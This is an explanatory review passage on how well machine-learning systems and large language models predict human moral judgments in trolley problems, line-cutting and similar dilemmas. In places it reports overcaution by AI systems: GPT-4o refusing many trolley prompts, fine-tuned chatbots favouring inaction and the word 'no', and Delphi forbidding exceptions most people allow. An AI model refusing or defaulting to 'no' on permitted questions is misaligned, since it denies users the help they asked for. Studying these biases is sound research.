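The published list for the final model contains 211 weights by my count, up from 22 at the start. Each has a readable label, but I doubt a person could take in the whole list, which was Guarini's test for a surveyable standard.

The weights are also hard to interpret individually because many of them overlap. The term for humans against animals is 1.034. Every such dilemma also involves one of two other terms, depending on whether the car is heading for the humans (0.828) or the animals (−0.207). Apart from rounding, the first number is the difference between the other two, so different combinations of the three weights could give the same predictions. The invented penalties for touching the victim and using his body had the same problem.

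The researchers also tried to find the extra terms automatically. They gave a statistical procedure every combination of two or three of the original facts and used it to discard the useless ones. This cut 1,562 terms to 181, and the resulting model was right 75.8% of the time, only 0.2 percentage points better than the hybrid they started from. The combinations were too small to capture a contrast such as all humans on one side and all animals on the other. A model has to check every kind of character at once to detect that, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as at least a twenty-way combination. A person sees the contrast immediately and can write it as a single term, while the network can also construct it but needs far more data.

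### Do the discoveries hold for new people?

The researchers tested three of the new effects in experiments on Mechanical Turk with about 2,000 people, and published their predictions in advance. In the first experiment, people chose between saving a dog and saving a human. When the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, 89% saved an ordinary man but only 65% saved a criminal. People saved criminals less often than they saved homeless men, old men and ordinary men in all 18 comparisons.

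The figures in the original survey were 81% for the man and 50% for the criminal. The man's figure was higher in both groups, but approval of saving the criminal differed by 15 points between them. A model fitted to the website's visitors would have ranked the two dilemmas correctly for the new group but got both percentages wrong.

The second effect concerned children who cross illegally. In the survey, people forgave them more readily when no adult was with them, perhaps because a child alone may not know better. The researchers report that the experiment mostly confirmed this, with three of four predicted differences reaching significance. But the differences in the printed results run in the opposite direction, which contradicts the survey unless the column labels were swapped. When the car was heading for a boy, 64% of survey responses saved him if he was alone and 52% if he was with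 a man. In the experiment, the figures were 64% and 71%.

The third effect was that less valued people get less benefit of the doubt. Without a crossing signal, nobody knows whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, the share of people who saved her was halfway between the shares for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man, only 14% saved him, below the halfway point of 25%. All eight of the researchers' predictions about this effect were correct.

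### What happens with Footbridge?

The contest's test dilemmas differed from the training dilemmas only in how they combined familiar characters. The network has 42 inputs: twenty for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. None can represent a shove or a body that stops a vehicle. The closest description of Footbridge that these inputs allow is five men ahead of the car and one man to the side, which is also the closest description of Switch, Loop and the other three cases. The network would have to make the same prediction for all six, although people approve of Switch far more often than of Footbridge.

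Programs that apply double effect separate Switch from Footbridge without any training data, but in the Moral Machine every death is a side effect, so they can only compare the numbers of deaths. In the earlier version of the contest, a model with one value for all humans and another for all animals was right 63.0% of the time. A program that applies double effect would probably do about as well, and its only basis for choosing between a doctor and a criminal would be a preference for not swerving.

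The contest therefore can't show whether a learned model would predict judgments in trolley problems better than double effect does. Testing that would require many stories that vary the causes of death as thoroughly as the Moral Machine varied the victims. A network would also need inputs that can describe those causes, or the ability to read the stories, as large language models do.

### Predicting who may cut in line

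*When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) examines an everyday rule, waiting in line, rather than the rule against killing. The researchers described 25 situations in which somebody wants to cut in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, including one where a deli customer only needs a new spoon. They kept answers from 301 people, each of whom judged the situations for one location.

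No simple rule matched participants' judgments about cutting in line. For example, a rule that allows cutting whenever the person doesn't want the main thing the line is for can't explain why approval varied by degrees among situations the rule treats alike. Participants also estimated how cutting would affect the people waiting and the person cutting, how likely the situation was, and what would happen if everyone in it were allowed to cut. Their verdicts were most strongly related to the last of these estimates.

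In the researchers' three-layer model, the location and the reason for cutting affect a person's estimates, which in turn affect the verdict. The location can also affect the verdict directly. In the simpler of two versions, the program takes each estimate separately and finds the most common answer among people who gave a similar estimate for that situation. It then predicts the answer it found for most of the estimates.

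Both versions predicted slightly better than XGBoost, a popular machine learning method that combines many decision trees. But the comparison favored them, because the researchers left the other methods at their default settings and used the full set of answers to design their own model's structure. It also used only about 2,500 judgments, and the simple models in the Moral Machine contest were also ahead with that little data.

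The model's structure doesn't help it with unfamiliar cases, because it stores people's answers for each of the 25 situations and has none for new ones. It also needs a person's estimates before it can predict the verdict. Awad and colleagues suggest the approach could extend to other rules, but somebody would have to choose new questions for each one.

### Can a program learn the rules themselves?

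In all these models, a person chooses which factors can matter, and the weights are learned from data. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) propose in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* that children learn morality in much the same way. A child starts with a few abstract principles about whose welfare matters, such as relatives', the group's or everybody's, and learns the weights. A child who sees an aunt give up her afternoon for a cousin, but not for a stranger, can infer that the aunt gives relatives a high weight and predict what she will do for relatives the child has never met.

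Children can learn what other people value without coming to share those values, so the theory adds two motives for changing their own. Children move their own weights towards those of people they care about. They also adjust their weights to fit their feelings about individuals, so a child who grows fond of one outsider may come to value outsiders in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explore this theory in simulations, and Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine applies part of it to real choices. Both studies address whose welfare counts, but not the difference between using a person and harming one as a side effect.

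Shaun Nichols and colleagues came closer to that kind of distinction in 2016, when they asked how a child could learn that a rule forbids causing a harm but not letting it happen, even though adults rarely explain the difference. Their answer uses the size principle from theories of word learning. If the examples all fit a narrow rule, each one makes a broad rule less likely, because other kinds of example could also have turned up under the broad rule.

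Suppose there are ten ways to cause a certain harm and ten ways to let it happen, and a child sees five violations, all of which involve causing it. If the rule forbids only causing the harm, the child had a one in ten chance of seeing each example. If it also forbids letting the harm happen, the chance was one in twenty. The five examples therefore favour the narrower rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. If both rules seemed equally likely at first, the child should now be 97% confident in the narrower one.

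This offers an alternative to Mikhail's claim that part of the moral grammar must be innate, because it shows how a few examples could be enough to learn a rule. But it assumes that the examples are a fair sample of violations. If adults scold children for hitting mainly because hitting is easier to notice than failing to help, the lack of scolding for omissions is weaker evidence about the rule. The child must also have both rules in mind before the examples can favour one. A program that learned double effect this way would need "harm as a means" among its candidate rules, and examples in which people condemned harm as a means but accepted the same harm as a side effect.

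A project funded by the John Templeton Foundation aims to learn "algorithmic moral grammars" from people's decisions in hundreds of complex situations. It uses Bayesian program learning, which searches for short programs that explain the data. This would produce readable rules without anyone writing them by hand, though the search still needs a vocabulary to build them from.

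## Do large language models answer as people do?

Like most people, large language models answer that the agent may turn the trolley in Switch, but their answers to Footbridge vary widely with the model and the wording of the question.

A language model takes the story's text as input, so nobody has to decide beforehand which event is the harm or whether a death is a means. The model must itself carry out the steps Mikhail called conversion rules, such as inferring a collision from a trolley and a man on the track. Unlike the Moral Machine network, which could not represent a shove, it also has no fixed list of inputs.

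Developers train these models in two stages, and both can affect the answers. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. That text includes many discussions of trolley problems, often with the usual verdicts, so a model can give the majority's answer by recalling it. During fine-tuning, developers adjust the model to behave like a helpful and harmless assistant. This may teach it to avoid recommending killing anyone, whatever the scenario.

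A language model's input includes everything earlier in the conversation, so the model could in principle show order effects like those in people. Several of the studies below rule this out by sending each question as a separate request.

### Delphi and the line at the deli

Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi, a language model, on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday conduct. They introduced it in 2021 and published a journal version of the work in 2025. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that models of this type score about 70% to 85% on test questions from the data sets they were trained on.

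Jin and colleagues tested how large language models handle unfamiliar cases, using 148 short stories in which somebody might break a rule. None of the stories is a trolley problem: 66 are about cutting in line, 54 about damaging a neighbour's property and 28 about jumping noisily into a summer camp's pool. The stories change one detail at a time, and people's answers change with them. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5% would let an airline passenger skip the line three hours before a flight.

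They also tested a prompting method called MoralCoT. They asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, a series of questions based on a theory of how people judge exceptions to rules. The questions cover the purpose of the rule, whether breaking it here would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt, and the last question asks for the verdict.

| Method | Correct verdicts | F1 score | Average error in predicting the share who approve |
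|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 60.8% | 46.0 | – |
| Delphi | 61.3% | 48.5 | 42 points |
| GPT-3 | 59.0% | 52.3 | 27 points |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64.4% | 53.9 | 38 points |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1% | 64.5 | 38 points |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises a model that does well only on the more common verdict. Delphi had this problem. It did hardly better than a program that always outputs "no", and in about 98% of its errors it forbade an exception that most people would allow.

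MoralCoT improved the F1 score by more than ten points, but nearly all of the gain came from the stories about cutting in line, where the score rose from 42 to 62. On property damage it rose by less than a point. The graded match did not improve, and GPT-3 came closer than MoralCoT to the share of people who approved.

There is also reason to doubt that the theory's steps produced the gain. When Jin and colleagues checked InstructGPT's answers about the purpose of each rule, the answers scored 37, below the 42 for random guessing. Perhaps the questions helped by drawing the model's attention to the story's details, even when it answered badly.

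### Switch and Footbridge, asked in four ways

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put Switch and Footbridge to two OpenAI models a thousand times each. The prompt for Switch read "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for a yes or no and the number of deaths. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5% of the time, while o1-mini, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, did so 99.2% of the time. In Footbridge the figures were 0% and 40.1%. Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that more capable models give more utilitarian answers, meaning ones that minimise deaths.

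*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment and varied the prompt. One version described the case in full instead of naming it. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Model | Switch, named | Switch, described | Footbridge, named | Footbridge, described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
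| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's figure for the named version of Switch is low because it refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies, not because it objected to turning the trolley. With a full description, it always answered "yes". Reasoning therefore made no real difference in Switch once the prompt was clear, but it did in Footbridge, where the two reasoning models often endorsed the push and the other two never did.

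In another version, Himmelreich asked whether the act was "morally permissible", which is closest to the question in the Harvard survey. In that survey, 89% of people accepted Switch and 11% accepted Footbridge. GPT-4o answered "yes" 99% of the time for Switch and 0% for Footbridge, which matches the majority human verdict in both cases but is more extreme than the human split. The figures were 100% and 53% for o3-mini, and 100% and 92% for GPT-4o-mini, which barely distinguished between the cases. GPT-4o-mini's answers to Switch are also hard to interpret, because it still output "yes" when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

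These percentages also depend on the date. Pfeffer and colleagues got 41.5% from GPT-4o on the named version of Switch. Himmelreich used the same version of the model and the same prompt, and got 30% on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. A change in OpenAI's safety filters may explain the drop, but Himmelreich could not confirm this. A single figure for a model therefore describes its answers to one prompt on one day, a problem that surveys of people do not have to the same degree.

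Researchers also differ in how they handle refusals. Himmelreich counted them separately. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the dilemmas from earlier human studies, and when a model refused to answer, the study repeated the question with a standard instruction to choose an option. The second method yields a complete set of verdicts, but includes some that the model at first declined to give.

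On a wider set of dilemmas, models agree with people fairly often. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models made the same choice as a human "System 1" (fast, intuitive) vote in 62% to 88% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 matched that vote in 80% of cases when the prompt spelled out the consequences of each choice, and in 84% when it didn't.

### Is it a preference for doing nothing, or for the word "no"?

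A model that answers against pushing the man in Footbridge may do so because pushing would use him as a means, or because it favours inaction in any dilemma. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for a bias towards inaction. The models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good.

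In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. This happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule, Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, so respect for rules can't be the whole explanation. The bias was clearer in the other problems, where people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

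The models also favoured the answer "no". The researchers used two versions of everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, asking about an action in one and about not doing it in the other. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to fine-tuning. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version with pretraining alone did not, and neither did Centaur, a version other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is good evidence about Llama, though companies fine-tune their models in different ways. It suggests that a model can move further from human answers when developers train it to give answers people like.

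*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of dilemmas. In one, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the question is whether you will have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die answers "yes" and then "no", while someone who thinks it should live gives the opposite answers. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

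| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The number with a B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and in all three families the larger model was more consistent. Answering every question by coin toss would favour the same outcome in half of the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini did hardly better than chance and the smallest Gemma and Llama models did worse.

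These rates come from 218 dilemmas that Lee and colleagues chose for their difficulty. A language model had given conflicting answers to them when told to reason like different kinds of moral philosopher. In a random sample of all the valid dilemmas in the study, the average rate of "no" to both was 17% instead of 30%. A more serious limitation is that "no" always means doing nothing in this test, so the rates cannot distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". Models told to consider moral principles before answering said "no" to both less often, but sometimes said "yes" to both more often.

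In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separates the influences on a yes-or-no answer by changing only how the question is asked. Huang collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten models in the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, with varying amounts of reasoning. Each dilemma includes an option that breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Huang asked the models either whether they approved of this option or whether they opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" appeared first in the prompt.

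For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off scored −0.91 when "yes" came first, on a scale from −1 (always answering "no") to +1 (always answering "yes"). Huang's breakdown implies a score of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average, −0.70, measures the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, measures its bias towards whichever option comes last.

Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced the labels and their order. A model may still tend to affirm whichever verdict is in the question, agreeing in one prompt that it approves of the act and in another that it opposes it. Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment. It was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at +0.04.

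GPT-5.6-Luna had the opposite profile. Without reasoning, it scored −0.08 on the ordinary yes-or-no test, which looks almost unbiased, but its verdict attachment was +0.42, the highest of all. Perhaps its pulls towards affirming and towards the word "no" cancel out in the ordinary format. Claude Sonnet 5 also tended to affirm, at +0.26 and +0.32 in two settings. Claude Opus 5 had small scores on every component with maximum reasoning, but was sensitive to the word, the position and the label with reasoning off.

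So the tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 does not describe all the newer models. Huang also found that the models have fairly stable underlying opinions. When a model stated its decision in free text and a second model classified it, the results had a median correlation of 0.87 with the first model's numerical ratings of the same options. Researchers who want to compare a model with people, which was not Huang's aim, should therefore average over many wordings or let the model answer freely.

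### Driverless cars in a hundred languages

Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave the Moral Machine's dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. The models broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from people in distinct ways. The models' preferences were also more uncompromising than people's, as were GPT-4o's answers to Switch and Footbridge.

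Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies presented the options distorted their results. Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold. That seems right for the exact sizes of the preferences, but a preference for humans over pets might well remain under better controls.

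Translation is another way to change the wording while keeping the dilemma. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models' answers in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses. Most of the models did not align strongly with people's preferences. Alignment was about as good in languages with little training text as in languages with a lot. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) found that a single model's preferences differ between languages and sometimes differ strongly from people's. The two findings are compatible because a model can differ from people by the same amount in two languages but in different directions.

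Because these dilemmas all resemble Switch, a model that matched people perfectly on them might still accept the push in Footbridge.

### What changes when models confer, or see a picture

People in groups are more willing than individuals to accept harming one person for the benefit of many. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ. Two or three copies of a model discussed a dilemma for six rounds and rated the harmful act from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these ratings with those of a single copy.

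In dilemmas where the agent harms somebody directly, as in Footbridge, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. It had no significant effect in dilemmas like Switch. The increase was largest for Gemma 3, whose odds were multiplied by about 5.2. GPT-4.1's ratings changed significantly only in groups of three.

The language models therefore changed in the same direction as people, but their answers followed a different pattern. An earlier study using the CNI model found that human groups become more sensitive to consequences. In the language models, Keshmirian and colleagues instead found either less sensitivity to norms or a greater tendency to treat strangers and friends alike. These findings describe the models' answers rather than how the models work, but they show that a similar shift in verdicts can come from weighting the same considerations differently.

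Pictures can also change a model's answers. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) presented dilemmas as text, as an image with the text embedded in it, and as a caption the model had written for that image. They varied the ratio of lives saved to lives lost from 1:10 to 10:1.

With text, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act rose from 0.1 at the worst ratio of lives saved to lives lost to 0.6 at the best. People also approve more when an act saves more lives. With the image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. The change was even larger for LLaVA-v1.6-34B, whose probability of acting rose from about 0.1 with text to nearly 1 with images. Captions gave much the same results as text, and all the models could read the embedded text accurately, so neither extra detail nor illegible writing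 explains the change. The larger of two Qwen3-VL models was more consistent, which suggests the problem may shrink as models improve.

### Have the models seen the answers already?

Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text includes test questions or discussions of them. Contamination affects trolley problems more than almost any other moral question. A model that approves of acting in Switch but not in Footbridge may be using a distinction that it would apply to new cases, or it may be repeating what philosophers and psychologists have written about these two.

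Himmelreich's comparison of named and described cases does little to separate the two explanations. A prompt that only names the case forces the model to remember it, but the wording also affected how often the models refused. For o3-mini in Footbridge, refusals fell from 86% to zero when the prompt described the case, so the rise in "yes" answers shows little about memory. A full description of Footbridge is also easy to recognise.

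New stories are a better test. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) produces them from causal graphs, which are diagrams of what causes what. The harm is a means to the good result in one type of graph and a side effect in the other. GPT-4 fills in the people and events, and a template joins them into a story. Each scenario has eight versions, which also vary in whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it.

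The method produced 50 scenarios and 400 stories. The researchers tested ten of the scenarios on 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. All three rated an act as less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable. Avoidability affected people's ratings much more than whether the harm was a means or a side effect (0.24 against 0.09 in the researchers' analysis). Harmful actions did not seem worse than harmful omissions, contrary to most earlier research.

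These stories contain no runaway vehicle, so the models can't have simply recalled the verdict on Footbridge. In one, an architect called Noor renovates a park, which leaves residents without it for a while. But in the version where the harm is a means, the key sentence begins with "As a means to". A model could lower its rating whenever that phrase appears, without working out the causal structure, just as the program that sorts the six trolley stories searches for a phrase. The result would be stronger if the stories showed the causal structure through events alone.

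GPT-4's role in writing the test stories is another reason for caution. It could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it generated both versions together, so Fränken and colleagues had to request them separately. GPT-4 also judged stories it had helped write. The harms in the stories are mild because severe harms had masked the other effects in earlier work, so the findings may not extend to killing.

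Similar wording can mislead a model even when a story is new. Jin and colleagues measured whether InstructGPT gave similar verdicts to stories with similar texts. The correlation was only 0.19 across all their stories, but 0.90 among those about cutting in line for a bathroom. To rule out reliance on similar wording, researchers need pairs of stories that share nearly all their words but get different answers from people. Loop and Man-in-front are a good basis for such pairs if researchers move them to a new setting and remove the phrase that gives the answer away. Researchers can also use a generator to make new stories once the old ones appear in training text.

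### Giving a model ranked rules

Instead of relying on whatever a model has learned, a designer can write moral rules into the prompt. Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *CORDA*, tested how well this works with 90 dilemmas and ten fairly small models. One prompt describes Footbridge and gives two rules in order of priority:

1. Do not cause direct physical harm to humans.
2. Minimise the total number of humans harmed.

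A model that follows this list must not push the man, but it would have to if the order were reversed. The researchers also gave the model each dilemma without any rules to see which priorities it applies by default.

Without rules, nine of the ten models put avoiding direct harm ahead of reducing total harm. This fits the majority's verdict on Footbridge, but the scoring may explain part of the result. CORDA counts a refusal or an unreadable answer as doing nothing, which in Footbridge also obeys the rule against direct harm.

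All ten models changed their choices when the prompt included rules. Their average scores for following them ranged from 0.841 for Command-R 7B to 0.924 for Gemma 4 26B, where 1 is perfect. These scores sound high, but the formula behind them is very lenient about lower-ranked rules. It comes from Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, who illustrate it with a dilemma that has three options. Doing nothing kills five people, throwing a switch kills three, and pushing somebody onto the track kills one. The rule against personal harm has a weight of 200 and the rule about minimising deaths has a weight of 1, so

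score = (200 × compliance with the higher rule + 1 × compliance with the lower rule) / 201.

Compliance with the rule about deaths is 1 minus the number of deaths divided by five. Working out the scores for both orders of the rules gives these results:

| Option | Deaths | Score if "no personal harm" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
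| Throw the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When the ban on personal harm comes first in the list, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that throws the switch. An agent can therefore average above 0.9 without ever following the lower rule. This is also why Singh and colleagues warn against comparing scores between different lists of rules. Most models scored 0.87 to 0.99 on lists that began with a ban on direct harm and 0.72 to 0.93 on lists that only ranked outcomes, but those figures alone don't show that bans are easier to follow.

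The results for individual rules are better evidence. Models followed prohibitions such as "avoid killing" more reliably than instructions to choose the option with the least total harm. Several also failed to put humans before animals, or animals before robots, when the prompt told them to. A logic program such as ACORDA doesn't have this weakness because it applies its constraints every time, whereas a rule in a prompt is only one influence on a model's answer, and tendencies learned in training can override it.

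The two approaches divide the work sensibly, with the designer supplying the principle and the model deciding from the story whether it applies. But that decision can be as difficult as writing an encoding. The two rules above permit the agent to act in Switch and forbid the push in Footbridge. In Loop, the verdict depends on whether steering a trolley into a man counts as "direct physical harm". A model will forbid the act, as double effect would, if it classifies the steering this way, and permit it otherwise. CORDA tests only whether models follow the list, and does not compare their choices with people's.

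MoralityGym applies ranked rules to agents that act instead of answering questions. It consists of 98 small simulated worlds, based on variations of the trolley problem, in which an agent moves around a grid, pulls levers and pushes characters. The agents, which are not language models, learn by trial and error, with a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a small penalty for every step. The simulation records when an agent has harmed somebody by pushing, so here too a person decided in advance what counts as personal harm.

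Rosen and colleagues found that existing methods for training agents safely have serious limitations in these worlds. These methods typically maximise the reward while keeping each kind of harm below a fixed limit. In the three-option dilemma, every option breaks a limit of zero deaths, and the limits give the agent no way to rank the breaches by severity.

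## Does giving the same answers show that a system reasons morally?

No, because a program can give the same answers as people without reasoning morally. Researchers can rule out many such programs with further tests. But whether a system that passes them all reasons morally depends on what moral reasoning is, and philosophers disagree about that.

The inference from matching answers to moral reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

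1. The system gives the same verdicts on trolley problems as people do.
2. People reach those verdicts by moral reasoning.
3. Any system that gives the same verdicts as people reaches them in the same way.
4. So the system reaches its verdicts by moral reasoning.

Surveys can check whether a system's answers match people's, but the result depends on how closely they must agree. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two ChatGPT models with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with people's average ratings but were clearly off in 52 of the 60 situations.

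It is hard to establish that people reach their verdicts by reasoning. On Greene's account, people oppose pushing the man in Footbridge largely because of a strong emotional reaction, so a system that gave the same answer would be matching the result of a feeling. On Mikhail's account, people apply legal rules without being aware of it, which counts as reasoning only if reasoning can be unconscious. A neural network could more easily meet that broader definition, because it wouldn't have to be able to state its steps.

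Premise 3 is false, and a very short program is enough to show it.

### A table with six entries

The program stores the majority's verdict on each of the six cases and looks it up when someone types the case's name. Its answers match the majority's perfectly, but it doesn't compare numbers of lives, trace causes or represent anyone's intentions. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised the same objection to judging intelligence by conversation. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length.

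Someone who still thinks a match is evidence can replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that a system is probably reasoning if it matches people on many cases its designers did not foresee. A lookup table soon becomes impractical for this. If 40 yes-or-no details of a story could affect the verdict, the table would need 2⁴⁰ entries, or about 1.1 trillion. A system that matches people on such stories must be using a shortcut, which may or may not have anything to do with morality.

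Researchers can test whether a program relies on a shortcut by changing the stories. Suppose three programs all forbid the act in Loop. One looks up a stored verdict, another searches the text for the statement that the heavy object is a man, and the third checks whether the five would survive if the man weren't there.

| Change to the Loop story | Stored verdicts | Phrase search | Test for means |
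|---|---|---|---|
| None | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| The trolley becomes a runaway barge on a canal | No answer | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| The story no longer calls the man a heavy object | No answer | Permissible | Impermissible |
| A boulder behind the man would stop the trolley anyway | No answer | Impermissible | Permissible |

The boulder changes the result of the test for means because it changes what the man contributes to the rescue. Removing the phrase does not change the result, because it changes nothing of moral importance. The result of the phrase search changes when the phrase is missing, but not when the boulder is added. By this standard, a language model does badly if, as Oh and Demberg found, its answers change when the options are relabeled.

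Researchers can test a system's stated reasons in a similar way. If a system forbids the act in Loop "because the man's body stops the trolley", it should change its verdict when the boulder is added. If it still forbids the act but gives a new reason, the original reason probably had little to do with the verdict.

People don't always pass these tests either. Most people in the Harvard survey who accepted Switch and rejected Footbridge could not give a sufficient explanation. If moral reasoners had to be able to state their principles, most of these people would not qualify, but many language models would, because they produce principles fluently whether or not they use them. Requiring verdicts to change with the relevant facts is fairer, but it can still be too strict for individuals, who seldom judge Loop and Man-in-front differently when they see both. The requirement works better with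 large contrasts, such as Switch and Footbridge, or with averages over many people.

People judge Switch more harshly after considering Footbridge. A system that showed the same order effect would match people's answers more closely, but only by copying what looks like a mistake.

### The moral Turing test

In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a broader comparison, the moral Turing test, based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A judge reads a person's and a machine's answers to moral questions without knowing which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart.

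A machine could fail this test by giving better answers than the person, which would reveal that it was the machine. Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative version (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*). The judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person. A table of six verdicts would fail either version as soon as the judge asked for a reason.

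Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test in 2016. Scheutz had earlier helped build the trolley model that scores every event. They object that the test rewards imitation, so a machine can pass by deception or despite poor reasoning. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to, because the people it imitates have faults. They recommend verification instead, which means designing a system whose reasoning is transparent and reliably indicates what it will do.

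Verifying a system is slightly different from showing that it reasons. Anyone can verify the table of six verdicts, because its whole process is visible and its output is completely predictable, but the table doesn't reason. Arnold and Scheutz can accept this, because they want to know whether a machine will act well and can account for what it does. For a robot in a hospital, that matters more than whether its processing counts as reasoning.

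Bohn defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*. In 2024, Diane Proudfoot compared it with Turing's original, and Bohn published a further defence in 2025.

### Judging explanations without knowing who wrote them

Aharoni and colleagues ran a modified version of both tests with 286 American adults. Participants read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts included robbing somebody at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Each pair had one passage by a student and one by GPT-4. The researchers chose the best student answers from a class of 68, but used GPT-4's first answer each time.

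At first the participants didn't know a computer was involved, and only seven guessed it. They preferred GPT-4's passages on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, with no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was moderate. On average, participants chose GPT-4 in about two more pairs than they chose the student when asked which writer they agreed with more, and in about three more when asked which was more intelligent.

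The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. They were correct about 71% of the time, and 80% of them got more than half of the pairs right. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Participants most often mentioned word choice and length as clues. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages.

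Style may also explain why participants preferred GPT-4, as a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), argues. The objection is plausible because the acts were easy to judge. Almost everyone can already see that armed robbery is wrong, so the passages could differ in little besides how well they were written.

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, used harder cases, including Switch and Footbridge. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models from the GPT-3.5 family, then asked 153 other people to identify the source. These participants were right 64% of the time for the earlier model and 71% for the later one, so the more advanced model was, if anything, easier to detect.

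In "personal" dilemmas like Footbridge, participants agreed more with the later model than with the human writers. This doesn't show that they preferred its reasoning, because the measure of agreement combined the verdict with the justification. The later model rejected harmful acts in these dilemmas more consistently than people did, and participants who also rejected them would have agreed with it for that reason alone.

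Participants agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right. They relied on cues such as typos, length and the use of "I" to decide who had written an answer. This supports Arnold and Scheutz's objection, because a designer could make a machine harder to detect by adding spelling mistakes, without improving its moral reasoning.

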